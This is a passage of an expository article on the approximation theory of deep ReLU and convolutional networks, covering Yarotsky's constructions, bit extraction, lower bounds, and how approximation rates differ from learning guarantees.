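# Approximation by deep convolutional networks, and why it does not guarantee learning

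## Convolutional networks and the three sources of error

A convolutional neural network is a function built in layers, where each layer slides a short list of weights along its input and does the same arithmetic at every position. Engineers use these networks mainly to classify images and other signals. Approximation theory concerns how closely a network of a given size can match a target function if every weight can be chosen with full knowledge of the target. Statistical learning theory concerns the network that results from fitting the weights to a limited number of examples. The two subjects share a lot of vocabulary, so it is easy to mistake a theorem about approximation for a guarantee about learning.

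### A convolutional layer by hand

The smallest component of a network is the neuron, which Petersen and Zech (2024) define in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* as a map from an input vector x to σ(w·x + b). It takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant b called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function σ. The activation function here is almost always the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same input, and a feedforward network passes each layer's output to the next. In what follows, d is the number of coordinates in the input, L is the depth (the number of hidden layers), and W is the number of weights and biases that training can adjust freely.

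In a fully connected layer, every neuron has its own weight for every input. A convolutional layer is far more economical. Take the signal (0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0), a small bump, and the three-weight filter (−1, 2, −1). Lay the filter over the first three entries, multiply and add:

(−1)(0) + (2)(1) + (−1)(3) = −1

One place to the right, the sum is −1 + 6 − 1 = 4. The next two positions both give −1, and the filter then reaches the end of the signal, with four outputs from six inputs. Padding the right-hand end with two zeros gives the filter two more positions, both with output 0, so the output is as long as the input and equals (−1, 4, −1, −1, 0, 0). Adding a bias of −1 to every entry and applying the ReLU gives (0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0), which reduces the bump to a single positive number.

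The stride, which is the distance the filter moves between outputs, was one above. With a stride of two, the layer would keep only positions 1, 3 and 5, which are all zero after the ReLU, and the bump would vanish. Pooling shortens a signal by replacing each group of neighbouring outputs with their maximum or average. Taking the maximum of each successive pair turns (0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0) into (3, 0, 0).

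If the bump moves one place to the right, to (0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0), the layer's output becomes (0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0), which is the old output shifted by one. Mathematicians call such a map equivariant. The maximum over all six outputs is invariant, since it is 3 in both cases. Neither property holds exactly in practice. A bump that slides off the end of the signal changes the answer, and pooling over pairs preserves equivariance only for shifts by an even number of places. In this example, the first shift changes the pooled output from (3, 0, 0) to (0, 3, 0), and a second shift leaves it unchanged.

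Real layers apply many filters side by side, and each of the parallel signals in a layer is a channel. Every output channel has a separate filter for each input channel and adds up the results. With filters of length s, J input channels and J output channels, that makes sJ² filter weights and J biases. Yang, Feng and Zhou (2024), in *On the rates of convergence for learning with convolutional neural networks*, analyse networks of this kind, with stride one, zeros at one end, ReLU activations and a last linear step that weights every value in the final layer. Their total comes to

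W = (sJ + 1)JL + (d + s − sJ)J,

which grows only linearly with depth. For s = 3 and J = 6, an inner layer has 114 free weights however long the signal is. A fully connected layer between the same sets of values would have 360,600 if the signal had length 100. The price of a short filter is a short reach: with s = 3 and stride one, a unit in the first layer depends on three inputs, one in the second layer on five, and one in layer L on at most 2L + 1.

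Padding conventions vary between papers, so a width from one paper may not carry over to another. Yang and colleagues note that several earlier papers pad the signal so that it gets longer at every layer.

### Measuring error

Suppose f is the target function and g is a network's approximation to it, both on the cube [0, 1]^d. The uniform error is the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)| on the cube. The mean-square error is the average of (f(X) − g(X))² when X follows the distribution of real inputs. If g is off by 1 on a region containing 1% of the inputs and exact elsewhere, the uniform error is 1 and the mean-square error is 0.01. The mean-square error never exceeds the square of the uniform error, whatever the distribution, which is why approximation theorists like uniform bounds.

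No useful bound holds for all functions at once, so theorems restrict the target to a smoothness class. The number r measures smoothness and is roughly the number of bounded derivatives. In a Sobolev ball of whole-number order r, all derivatives up to order r exist (in a weak sense that tolerates corners) and are bounded by a fixed constant. A Hölder ball also allows fractional r, written as r = q + β, where q is a whole number and 0 < β ≤ 1. Derivatives up to order q must be bounded by a constant B, and each derivative of order q may change by at most B|x − y|^β between points x and y. When r = 1, these are bounded functions with bounded steepness, known as Lipschitz functions. The function |x − ½| is Lipschitz but belongs to no Hölder ball with r > 1, because its slope jumps at ½.

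Learning adds randomness because the training examples are drawn from an unknown distribution P. Each example is a pair (X, Y) of an input and its label. A loss function measures the error of predicting f(X) when the label is Y, and the risk R(f) is the expected loss on a new pair drawn from P. Since P is unknown, we cannot compute R(f), but we can compute the empirical risk R_n(f), the average loss on the n training examples. An empirical risk minimiser is a network with the smallest R_n in the chosen class.

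Even the ideal predictor usually has some risk, because labels are noisy. For classification with labels −1 and 1, *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses the standard setup, in which risk is the probability of a wrong label. The best possible rule, the Bayes classifier, is the sign of η(x), the average label at x. If 90% of inputs like x carry the label 1, then η(x) = 0.8. The Bayes classifier predicts 1 there and is wrong 10% of the time, while predicting −1 would be wrong 90% of the time. Where η(x) is close to zero, choosing the wrong sign adds very little risk. Excess risk is a predictor's risk minus the Bayes classifier's risk, so it measures only avoidable error.

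In regression with squared loss, suppose Y = f₀(X) + noise, where the noise averages zero and is independent of X. Then (Y − f(X))² expands into the squared noise, a cross term and (f₀(X) − f(X))². The cross term averages to zero and the squared noise is the same for every f, so the excess risk is exactly the mean-square error between f and f₀. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bases its regression analysis on this identity.

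For other losses, there is a cruder bound. Gühring, Raslan and Kutyniok (2020), in *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that if the loss changes by at most C times the change in the prediction, a uniform error of ε adds at most Cε to the risk. Approximation theorists can then ignore P. Counting wrong labels is not such a loss, because the count jumps when a prediction crosses zero, so classification needs extra work.

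### The universal approximation theorem

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that one hidden layer is enough to approximate anything continuous. For every continuous f on the cube and every ε > 0, there is a finite sum

G(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x + b_m)

with |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point. His σ could be any continuous sigmoidal function, meaning one that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, reached much the same conclusion by another route.

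The ReLU is not sigmoidal, since it grows without limit, but a 1993 result by Leshno and colleagues covers it. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) states the modern form of this result, which is that a continuous activation function gives universal approximation exactly when it is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because adding neurons cannot raise the degree of the sum above beyond that of σ. If σ has degree 3, for example, the sum has degree at most 3.

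Cybenko's proof is by contradiction. Suppose the sums could not come close to some continuous function. Standard theorems of functional analysis then imply that there is a distribution of positive and negative mass over the cube, not zero everywhere, against which every neuron integrates to zero. A sigmoid approaches a step as it gets steeper, so the mass on each side of any plane through the cube must also total zero. Sums of steps can approximate sine and cosine waves, so the mass integrates to zero against every such wave too. Only a mass of zero everywhere has this property, which contradicts the fact that the mass is not zero everywhere.

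The argument does not construct a network, and it gives neither the number of neurons needed nor a method for finding their weights. Cybenko acknowledged that "we have focused only on existence", and he suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

In 1989, Hornik and his coauthors argued that if a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units or a target that is partly random. But "inadequate learning" covers two different problems. There may be too few examples to identify a good network, or training may fail to find the network that best fits the examples.

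### Splitting the excess risk

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, separate these troubles with a line of algebra. Fix a class of networks, say all those with one architecture. Let f_best be the network in the class with the smallest risk, f_fit the empirical risk minimiser, and f_out the network that training returns. Then

R(f_out) − R_Bayes = [R(f_best) − R_Bayes] + [R(f_fit) − R(f_best)] + [R(f_out) − R(f_fit)].

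The brackets are, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. They add up exactly because the middle terms cancel.

Approximation error depends on the architecture, the target and the distribution of inputs, but not on the training examples or the algorithm. Estimation error depends on the sample, and it would remain even if the optimiser found f_fit every time. Optimisation error depends on the training algorithm, the starting weights and when training stops. Bottou and Bousquet tabulate how the errors typically change with the choices a practitioner controls.

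| | Larger class of networks | More examples | Looser training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | falls | no change | no change |
| Estimation error | rises | falls | no change |
| Optimisation error | varies | varies | rises |
| Computing time | rises | rises | falls |

There is one oddity in the exact split. The optimisation error can be negative, because f_fit is the best network on the training examples and some other network may do better on new ones. Jiao and colleagues avoid this by measuring optimisation error on the training loss, as R_n(f_out) − R_n(f_fit), which cannot fall below zero. They pay for it by getting an inequality. Let Δ be the largest gap between R(f) and R_n(f) over all networks f in the class. Then

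R(f_out) ≤ R_n(f_out) + Δ
= R_n(f_fit) + optimisation error + Δ
≤ R_n(f_best) + optimisation error + Δ
≤ R(f_best) + optimisation error + 2Δ.

The third line holds because f_fit has the smallest training loss in the class. Subtracting the Bayes risk gives an excess risk of at most the approximation error plus the optimisation error plus 2Δ.

Almost all the statistical difficulty comes from Δ. For a network chosen in advance, the average training loss converges to the true risk by the law of large numbers. But f_fit is chosen for its low training loss, so the gap between training loss and true risk must be small for every network in the class at once. This is harder to achieve for richer classes, and covering numbers are one way to measure richness.

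Optimisation error is hard to bound because the training loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its weights. Jiao and colleagues stress that convergence to a point where the gradient is zero does not by itself bound the distance from the best achievable loss. Many analyses assume that this error is zero. Bottou and Bousquet analysed it for models that are linear in their parameters and have a convex loss. They compared four methods, including stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from one random example at a time. It was the worst of the four at minimising the training loss, but it gives the best guarantee on new data when computing time is the limit, because it gets through more examples in the time available.

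### A toy example

Suppose a model with k adjustable parameters has squared approximation error k⁻² and estimation error k/n, and that training is perfect. (The letter is k because the model need not be a network.) The k/n term is a simplification of a bound in Bottou and Bousquet, who have (k/n)log(n/k), up to a constant, under favourable conditions. The total is

k⁻² + k/n.

When n = 100, a model with k = 2 has an approximation error of 0.25 and an estimation error of 0.02, for a total of 0.27. With k = 6, the errors are about 0.028 and 0.06, for a total of about 0.088. With k = 50, the approximation error falls to 0.0004, about seventy times smaller than at k = 6, but the estimation error rises to 0.5, for a total of 0.5004. The fifty-parameter model is much better than the six-parameter model by the standards of approximation theory, but its total error is more than five times as large.

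The total is smallest when its derivative, −2k⁻³ + 1/n, is zero, which gives k³ = 2n and a minimum of 3(2n)^(−2/3). With 100 examples, the best k is about 5.8 and the total is roughly 0.088. With 10,000 examples, the best k rises to about 27 and the total falls to 0.004. The best model size therefore depends on the amount of data, which does not appear in an approximation theorem.

*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) calls it underfitting when the class is too simple and approximation error dominates, and overfitting when the class is too complex and estimation error dominates. The toy model assumes that the number of parameters is the right measure of complexity, which is often false for networks with more weights than examples. Jiao and colleagues describe bounds that limit the size of the weights instead of their number.

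### The curse of dimensionality

The toy model's approximation error fell quickly, as k⁻². In high dimensions it usually does not, and counting cells on a grid shows why.

We can approximate a function on the interval [0, 1] whose slope never exceeds 1 by cutting the interval into ten equal pieces and using a single value on each. The function cannot change by more than 0.1 within a piece, so the error is at most 0.1. Mukherjee and Talukdar turn this approximation into a network of ten step-shaped neurons, one for each piece. The same spacing needs 100 cells on a square and 10^d on a cube with d coordinates, which is ten billion for d = 10. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784. In general, a grid with cells of side δ has (1/δ)^d cells, and Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a ReLU construction for continuous functions that needs about that many neurons.

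Examples run short in the same way. With d = 10, 60,000 examples can land in at most 60,000 of the ten billion cells, or six in every million. We can only guess the function's values in the other cells, unless some assumption relates them to the cells that contain data.

Smoothness is one such assumption. With a polynomial on each cell instead of a constant, the error for a function of smoothness r shrinks like δ^r instead of δ. Reaching an error of ε then requires on the order of ε^(−d/r) cells. For a function of ten variables with r = 5, d/r is 2, the same as for a Lipschitz function on a square, though the constants are worse. In terms of the number of parameters k, the error is about k^(−r/d), and Yarotsky's bounds for deep ReLU networks have the same exponent, up to logarithmic factors.

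In the toy model, the squared approximation error is now k^(−2r/d) and the estimation error is still k/n, so the smallest total is of order n^(−2r/(2r+d)). Jiao and colleagues give this as the classical exponent for regression on Hölder classes. When r = 1, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many examples in one dimension, 64 times as many in ten, and about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as many in a hundred. For the 784 pixels of a small grey image, the factor is 2³⁹³, a number with 119 digits. People train accurate classifiers on images of that size, so the functions they fit must have much more structure than a bounded slope.

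## How many weights a deep ReLU network needs for a smooth function

The functions to be approximated lie in a Sobolev ball of whole-number order r on the d-dimensional cube, scaled so that no derivative up to order r exceeds 1 in absolute value. Error is measured uniformly over the cube. A grid with a polynomial on each cell reaches error ε with about ε^(−d/r) cells. A ReLU network cannot represent a nonlinear polynomial exactly, because every function it computes is piecewise linear. Yarotsky (2017), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, showed that deep networks can approximate polynomials with few weights, so the network needs hardly more weights than the grid has cells. This result is for feedforward networks without shared filters, and extending it to convolutional networks takes a further construction.

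### Squaring a number

The proof begins with one function of one variable, x² on the interval [0, 1]. Its building block is the tooth function

g(x) = 2x for x < ½, and g(x) = 2(1 − x) for x ≥ ½,

which climbs from 0 to 1 and comes back down. Three ReLU neurons compute it exactly, since g(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − ½) + 2σ(x − 1).

As x goes from 0 to ½, g(x) rises from 0 to 1, and as x goes from ½ to 1, it falls back to 0. Applying g again therefore gives a function, g(g(x)), with two teeth. Each further composition doubles the number of teeth, so after s rounds g_s is a sawtooth with 2^(s−1) teeth. A network with a single hidden layer would need a neuron for nearly every crease, or about 2^s neurons, while the deep network uses three per round.

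Let f_m be the function that equals x² at the points 0, 1/2^m, 2/2^m, …, 1 and runs straight between them. Over an interval of length h, the straight line lies above the curve by at most h²/4, at the midpoint. With h = 2^(−m), the error of f_m is therefore 2^(−2m−2). Passing from f_(m−1) to f_m means pulling the line down to the curve at the midpoint of each interval, and the drop is 4^(−m) at every midpoint. The correction is a row of identical tents, which is a sawtooth:

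f_(m−1)(x) − f_m(x) = g_m(x)/4^m.

Since f_0(x) = x, adding up the corrections gives

f_m(x) = x − g_1(x)/4 − g_2(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4^m.

For x = 0.3 and m = 4, the successive teeth are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8, so f_4(0.3) = 0.3 − 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.00625 − 0.003125 = 0.090625, while the true square is 0.09. The error at m = 4 is at most 2^(−10), or about 0.001, and each extra round divides this bound by four. Squaring to within ε thus takes a depth and a number of weights that are both of order ln(1/ε).

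This requires depth. Yarotsky also proved that a network with a fixed number L of hidden layers needs at least on the order of ε^(−1/(2L)) neurons to approximate any nonlinear, twice continuously differentiable function to within ε. This is because a network with U neurons has at most (2U)^L straight pieces along any line, and approximating a curve closely takes many short pieces. For an error of one in a million, nine rounds of the tooth function are enough, while a single hidden layer needs on the order of a thousand neurons.

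### From squares to smooth functions

A network that can square can also multiply, because

xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²].

The squaring network q works only on [0, 1]. For inputs of size up to A, Yarotsky divides by 2A before squaring and scales back afterwards:

xy ≈ 2A²[q(|x + y|/2A) − q(|x|/2A) − q(|y|/2A)].

(The published formula has the factor A²/8 in front, a mistake that affects only constants.) If q is accurate to within δ, the product is accurate to within 6A²δ. The approximate product is exactly zero when either factor is zero, because q(0) = 0 and the other two terms cancel.

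By chaining multiplications, the network can approximate any polynomial. It remains to use different polynomials in different parts of the cube without creating jumps at the borders. Yarotsky places (N + 1)^d grid points at spacing 1/N and gives each one a window function φ. The window is a product of d trapezoids, one for each coordinate, and it equals 1 near its grid point and falls to 0 before the next one. The windows add up to exactly 1 at every point of the cube, a property known as a partition of unity. Each window then multiplies the Taylor polynomial P of f at its grid point, with degree r − 1, and the sum is

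f_1(x) = Σ φ(x)P(x), taken over all grid points.

When r = 1, the polynomials are constants, and f_1 is a smoothed version of one value per cell.

At most 2^d windows are non-zero at any x. The standard bound on the remainder of a Taylor expansion then gives

|f(x) − f_1(x)| ≤ (2^d d^r / r!) N^(−r),

so an N of order ε^(−1/r) brings the error below ε/2.

The function f_1 expands into at most d^r(N + 1)^d terms. Each term is a Taylor coefficient times a product of at most d + r − 1 factors, each either a trapezoid or a distance from the grid point along one coordinate. A subnetwork with on the order of ln(1/ε) layers and weights computes each product. The subnetworks run in parallel, and the output neuron adds their results, with the Taylor coefficients as its weights. The computed products are exactly zero outside their windows, so at most 2^d windows contribute multiplication errors at a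 given x, and the total error can stay below the other ε/2.

This proves Yarotsky's theorem. For every ε between 0 and 1, one architecture can approximate every function in the class to within ε, with

depth at most c(ln(1/ε) + 1) and at most cε^(−d/r)(ln(1/ε) + 1) weights,

where c depends on d and r. Only the Taylor coefficients change from one target to another. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk (2019), in *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks*, removed the logarithm from the number of weights. Their network looks up the coefficients for the relevant cell and evaluates the polynomial once, instead of having separate multiplication hardware for every cell.

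### The bound for a small image

The small grey image has d = 784. If the target is only Lipschitz (r = 1) and the error ε is 0.1, then ε^(−d/r) is 10^784, not counting constants or logarithmic factors.

The constants in the published proof make N so large that the grid has about 10^188,000 points. Most of the excess comes from an unnecessary factor of 2^d in the error bound. The windows are non-negative and add up to 1, so f_1 is a weighted average of the local polynomials and the bound holds without that factor. N is then 15,680, and the grid has about 10^3,289 points.

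Extra smoothness does not make the bound practical either. To bring d/r down to 2, the target would need bounded derivatives up to order 392, and a single Taylor polynomial of degree 391 in 784 variables has more than 10^300 coefficients. The theorem describes how the number of weights grows as ε shrinks when d is small and fixed, but it cannot explain why networks of practical size work on images.

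### Lower bounds and what they assume

A cleverer construction might use fewer weights. Whether one exists depends on how the weights may vary with the target.

If the weights must vary continuously with the target function, a 1989 theorem of DeVore, Howard and Micchelli, which Yarotsky applies to networks, shows that an error of ε requires at least order ε^(−d/r) weights. To see why, take a network with W weights and divide the cube into N^d cells, using the smallest N for which N^d is greater than W. Put one smooth bump of width 1/N in each cell, with a height between −a and a. The maximum height a can be at most about N^(−r), or the bump's derivatives of order r would be too large. The combinations in which at least one bump has height a or −a form the surface of a cube with more than W dimensions. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous rule that assigns W numbers to each point of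 this surface must assign the same numbers to some pair of opposite points, which here are a function f and its negative −f. Both functions therefore get the same network. Since they differ by 2a at the peak of a tallest bump, the network's error is at least a for one of them, which is of order N^(−r), or W^(−r/d).

This argument applies to any model with W parameters that depend continuously on the target, not only to networks. The weights in Yarotsky's construction meet this condition, so his construction is optimal under this assumption, apart from the logarithmic factor. But the assumption is restrictive, because Kainen and coauthors showed in 1999 that the weights with the smallest error generally jump as the target changes, even in shallow networks.

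Without continuity, the available bound is weaker and comes from the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A network becomes a classifier if we replace its output with 1 when it is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. The VC dimension is the largest number of points on which this classifier can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s as the weights vary. For a ReLU architecture with W weights, the VC dimension is at most of order W².

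To apply this, put a bump of height a or no bump at all in each of the N^d cells. An architecture that can approximate all of these functions to within a/3 can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s at the centres of the cells. Its VC dimension must then be at least N^d. With ε = a/3, N^d is of order ε^(−d/r), so W² must be at least of that order and W at least of order

ε^(−d/(2r)).

The architecture must be the same for all targets, but the weights may depend on the target in any way. In the image example, the minimum number of weights falls from 10^784 to 10^392. For networks whose depth grows only like a power of ln(1/ε), a sharper VC bound raises the minimum back to ε^(−d/r), up to logarithmic factors. A large saving therefore requires much deeper networks.

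Yarotsky's 2017 results left a gap between the exponents d/r and d/(2r), but one result suggested that it matters whether the weights must depend continuously on the target function. He showed that if both the wiring and the weights may depend on the target, a Lipschitz function on an interval needs only on the order of 1/(ε ln(1/ε)) weights, slightly fewer than the 1/ε required when the weights are chosen continuously. His network stores a small set of correction shapes once and reuses them along the interval.

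### Packing many digits into one weight

In *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, Yarotsky (2018) closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds for continuous functions, with rates that depend on how fast the target can vary. For a Lipschitz target, very deep networks with a constant width of 2d + 10 neurons and depth proportional to W reach an error of order W^(−2/d) instead of W^(−1/d).

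The construction uses a coarse grid of about W cells and a fine grid of about W² cells, so each coarse cell contains about W fine ones. The network interpolates the target on the coarse grid in the ordinary way, then has to correct the interpolation on the fine grid. Storing each correction in a separate weight would take about W² weights.

Yarotsky rounds the corrections to whole multiples of a small step, chosen so that neighbouring points on the fine grid differ by at most one step. Suppose the corrections at five neighbouring points are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 1 steps. The changes are 0, +1, +1 and −1. Adding 1 to each change gives the digits 1, 2, 2 and 0, and these make up a single number in base three:

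0.1220 = 1/3 + 2/9 + 2/27 + 0 = 17/27 ≈ 0.630.

The network stores that number as one weight and decodes it by repeatedly multiplying by three and splitting off the whole part. Three times 17/27 is about 1.889, so the first digit is 1 and 0.889 remains. Three times that is about 2.667, so the second digit is 2 and 0.667 remains. The next multiplication gives exactly 2, so the third digit is 2 and nothing remains. Subtracting 1 from each digit recovers the changes, and a running total of the changes recovers the corrections.

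This technique is called bit extraction, and Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir used it in 1998 to prove lower bounds on VC dimension. A ReLU network cannot compute the whole part of a number exactly, because the whole part jumps and the network's output is continuous, but it can replace each jump with a steep ramp. If the weight holds K digits, the ramp must be narrower than 3^(−K), so its slope exceeds 3^K.

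Decoding each digit takes a fixed number of layers, so a weight with K digits requires a depth proportional to K. At the fastest rate, each of about W coding weights holds about W digits. Because the rounded corrections come from a finite list, a gradual change in the target leaves a coding weight unchanged for a while and then makes it jump. By the lower bound for continuous selection, every construction that reaches this rate has such jumps. The depth is also unavoidable. By the VC bound, a network with error W^(−p) on Lipschitz functions, where p is above 1/d, must have depth at least of order W^(pd−1)/ln W.

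### The phase diagram

Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk extended the result to every smoothness r > 0. For r > 1, the network must recover a whole Taylor polynomial in each fine cell. The coefficients in one cell nearly determine those in the next, so each coefficient needs only a correction from a fixed short list. The coding weights store these corrections.

The paper classifies the possible rates by the exponent p in the error W^(−p), where W is the number of weights. For p = r/d, logarithmic depth suffices, and the weights can depend continuously on the function being approximated. Between r/d and 2r/d, that dependence must be discontinuous, and the depth is of order W^(pd/r−1), which rises to order W at the upper end. Exponents above 2r/d are impossible for ReLU and every other piecewise polynomial activation function. The table compares the two ends of the feasible range, without constants.

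| | Exponent r/d | Exponent 2r/d |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for error ε | ε^(−d/r) | ε^(−d/(2r)) |
| Dependence on the target | can be continuous | must jump |
| Depth | ln(1/ε) | ε^(−d/(2r)) |
| Bits in each coding weight | ln(1/ε) | ε^(−d/(2r)) |
| Weights when d = 10, r = 5, ε = 0.001 | 1,000,000, with about 10 bits each | 1,000, with about 1,000 bits each |

The limit at 2r/d follows from counting bits. A classical theorem of Kolmogorov implies that specifying a function in the class to within ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/r) bits. A ReLU network of this kind decodes the digits of a weight one after another, so the number of usable bits in each weight is at most a constant times the depth. The depth cannot exceed W, so the W weights supply at most about W² usable bits, and W² must be at least on the order of ε^(−d/r).

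Other activation functions can avoid this limit. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk showed that a network with W weights that uses both the ReLU and a periodic function such as the sine can reach an error of exp(−c√W), with all the information about the target function stored in one weight. The periodic function lets the network find a digit of that weight by repeated halving instead of decoding all the digits before it. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk describe this result as purely theoretical.

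They also found that plain fully connected networks of width 2d + 10 come within a logarithmic factor of the fastest rate for every smoothness r, so the architecture does not have to be chosen to suit the target's smoothness.

All of these rates hide constants. Shen, Yang and Zhang (2019), in *Deep Network Approximation Characterized by Number of Neurons*, made them explicit for continuous functions. For any whole numbers a and b, and a target with slope at most 1, their network has a width of about 12a for large a, a depth of 12b + 14 and an average error of at most

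19√d (ab)^(−2/d).

On a square, a = 16 and b = 17 bring the error bound just below 0.1. The network then has 204 neurons in each of 218 layers, or about nine million weights. A grid of 64 cells with one value per cell achieves the same accuracy. The network's better exponent gives it an advantage over the grid only at much smaller errors. When d = 784, the product ab must be about 10^1,460 for the bound to reach 0.1.

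*Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) later extended the doubled exponent, known as superconvergence, to nearly all Sobolev and Besov classes for which it could hold, including classes of functions whose derivatives are bounded only on average. Such a function can concentrate its variation in a few places, so the proof uses a form of bit extraction that efficiently stores lists whose entries are mostly zero. *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions* (2024) expressed the rates in terms of both width and depth.

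### Counting bits instead of weights

Bit extraction makes the number of weights look like a poor measure of size. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, give an extreme example. The formula

θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, has three adjustable numbers and can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on [0, 1]. The three numbers simply need more and more digits.

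Mao and Xu therefore compare methods by the total number of bits, B. For a Sobolev class of smoothness r (with derivatives and error measured in mean square), no method can achieve an error below order B^(−r/d). Ordinary polynomials come within a logarithmic factor of that limit. For very deep ReLU networks, Mao and Xu obtained only B^(−2r/(3d)), which is worse than polynomials. They cautiously allowed on the order of W² bits per weight, and they note that a better construction might improve the exponent. The count by Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk suggests that it can improve. They use about W coding weights with about W bits each, so B is of order W² and an error of W^(−2r/d) equals B^(−r/d). Even on this more favourable count, the deep network only matches the limit, because the doubled exponent in W comes from putting more information in each weight.

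The slower rate also becomes the natural benchmark again when precision and weight size are limited. *Maximally Spread Out Measures and Implications for Phase Transitions in Approximation Theory* (2026) proves that ReLU networks with suitable limits on depth and on the number and size of their weights are optimal for r times differentiable functions.

*Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats width and weight precision separately, for Hölder classes with r ≤ 1 and networks of fixed depth. For ReLU networks of width H, the best possible mean-square error is of order (H² ln H)^(−2r/d), even when the weights can be arbitrarily large and precise. Li, Shen and colleagues also designed an activation function that joins a triangular wave to an exponential piece. With b bits per weight, its best mean-square error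 is of order (H²b)^(−2r/d). A fixed-depth network of width H has on the order of H² weights, so the total number of bits is of order H²b, and doubling the bits in every weight has the same effect on the rate as doubling the number of weights.

### Recovering the weights from noisy data

Packing many digits into each weight does not reduce the number of noisy examples needed to learn the target. To approximate a Lipschitz function on a square to within 0.01, the fine grid needs 10,000 cells, ignoring constants, and the very deep network stores their corrections in 100 weights with 100 digits each. Each digit describes the target in a particular fine cell, so without further assumptions the examples must cover all 10,000 cells. If the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, estimating the value in one cell to within about 0.01 by averaging takes about 100 examples, so the whole grid takes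 about a million. A network with 10,000 ordinary weights would need about as many.

The same conclusion follows from splitting the error into approximation and estimation error. Li and colleagues use a bound in which the estimation error is, up to logarithms, a quantity related to the VC dimension, divided by n. For a very deep network, this is about W²/n, and the squared approximation error is W^(−4r/d). If k = W², the total is k^(−2r/d) + k/n, the same as for the toy model with k ordinary parameters. The deep network therefore has fewer weights but is no more accurate with the same examples.

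Training is also difficult because the output is extremely sensitive to the coding weights. In the base-three example, if a fitting procedure returns 0.667 instead of 0.630, the digits become 2, 0, 0 and 0. The corrections after the initial 0 then change from 0, 1, 2 and 1 to 1, 0, −1 and −2, so a small error in one weight makes all four wrong. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, enough for only 33 base-three digits. Mao and Xu proved a general upper bound on this sensitivity that grows exponentially with depth. Under this bound, a small change in the weights could grow by a factor of about 10^152 in a network with a width of 30, a depth of 100 and weights no larger than 1. Real networks may be far less sensitive than that, but bit extraction depends on high sensitivity.

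The slope of the training loss gives almost no information about how gradient descent should adjust a coding weight. The decoded digits stay constant for nearly all values of the weight, so the slope with respect to it is zero there. In the narrow ramps between digits, the slope is enormous. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk did not study learning, but they concluded from the discontinuity that such networks "should be hard to train by usual gradient-based methods".

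This difficulty is separate from a shortage of examples. Li and colleagues proved that, with their special activation function, a network that nearly minimises the training loss attains the classical regression rate n^(−2r/(2r+d)), with no extra logarithmic factor. This holds both for a wide network with two bits per weight and for a fixed-size network with very precise weights, provided the total number of bits is of order n^(d/(2r+d)). The examples therefore contain enough information to choose good weights even for the fixed-size network. However, the theorem assumes a near-minimiser and gives no procedure for finding one.

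## Which maps convolutional networks can approximate at all

Cybenko's theorem covers networks in which every neuron has its own weights. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so the theorem does not carry over directly. The maps that convolutional networks can approximate depend on how the networks treat the edges of the signal.

Periodic padding treats the signal as a circle, so whatever slides off one end returns at the other. This makes every convolutional layer exactly equivariant, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. The whole network is then equivariant too, as is any map that such networks can approximate arbitrarily well, which rules out many targets. *Universal approximations of invariant maps by neural networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) showed that convolutional networks can approximate every continuous equivariant map.

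### Averaging over shifts

The simplest version of the proof starts from an ordinary network and makes it symmetric. Let f be an invariant target, which assigns the same number to a signal and to all its shifts. By the universal approximation theorem, some network g with one hidden layer is within ε of f on a given bounded set of signals and all their shifts. The network g may not be invariant, so we average its output over all shifts of the input. The average is invariant because shifting the input only reorders the terms.

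Averaging does not increase the worst error. If f equals 3 for some signal of length three, and g gives 3.03, 2.99 and 3.01 for its three shifts, the average is 3.01. In general, the error of the average is the average of the errors, so it is at most ε. This procedure is called symmetrisation. For an equivariant target, whose output is itself a signal, we shift the input, apply g, shift the output back and average the results.

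The symmetrised network is a convolutional layer in disguise. Take one hidden neuron of g, σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b), and apply it to the three shifts of the input. The results are

σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b),
σ(w₁x₂ + w₂x₃ + w₃x₁ + b),
σ(w₁x₃ + w₂x₁ + w₃x₂ + b).

Sliding the filter (w₁, w₂, w₃) round the circle gives exactly these values. If the neuron feeds several output positions, each connection becomes a separate channel, with the same filter rotated to match. For a signal of length d, the output at position k therefore has the form

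Σ c_j σ(w_j1 x_k + w_j2 x_(k+1) + … + w_jd x_(k+d−1) + b_j), summed over channels j,

where positions beyond d wrap round to the start.

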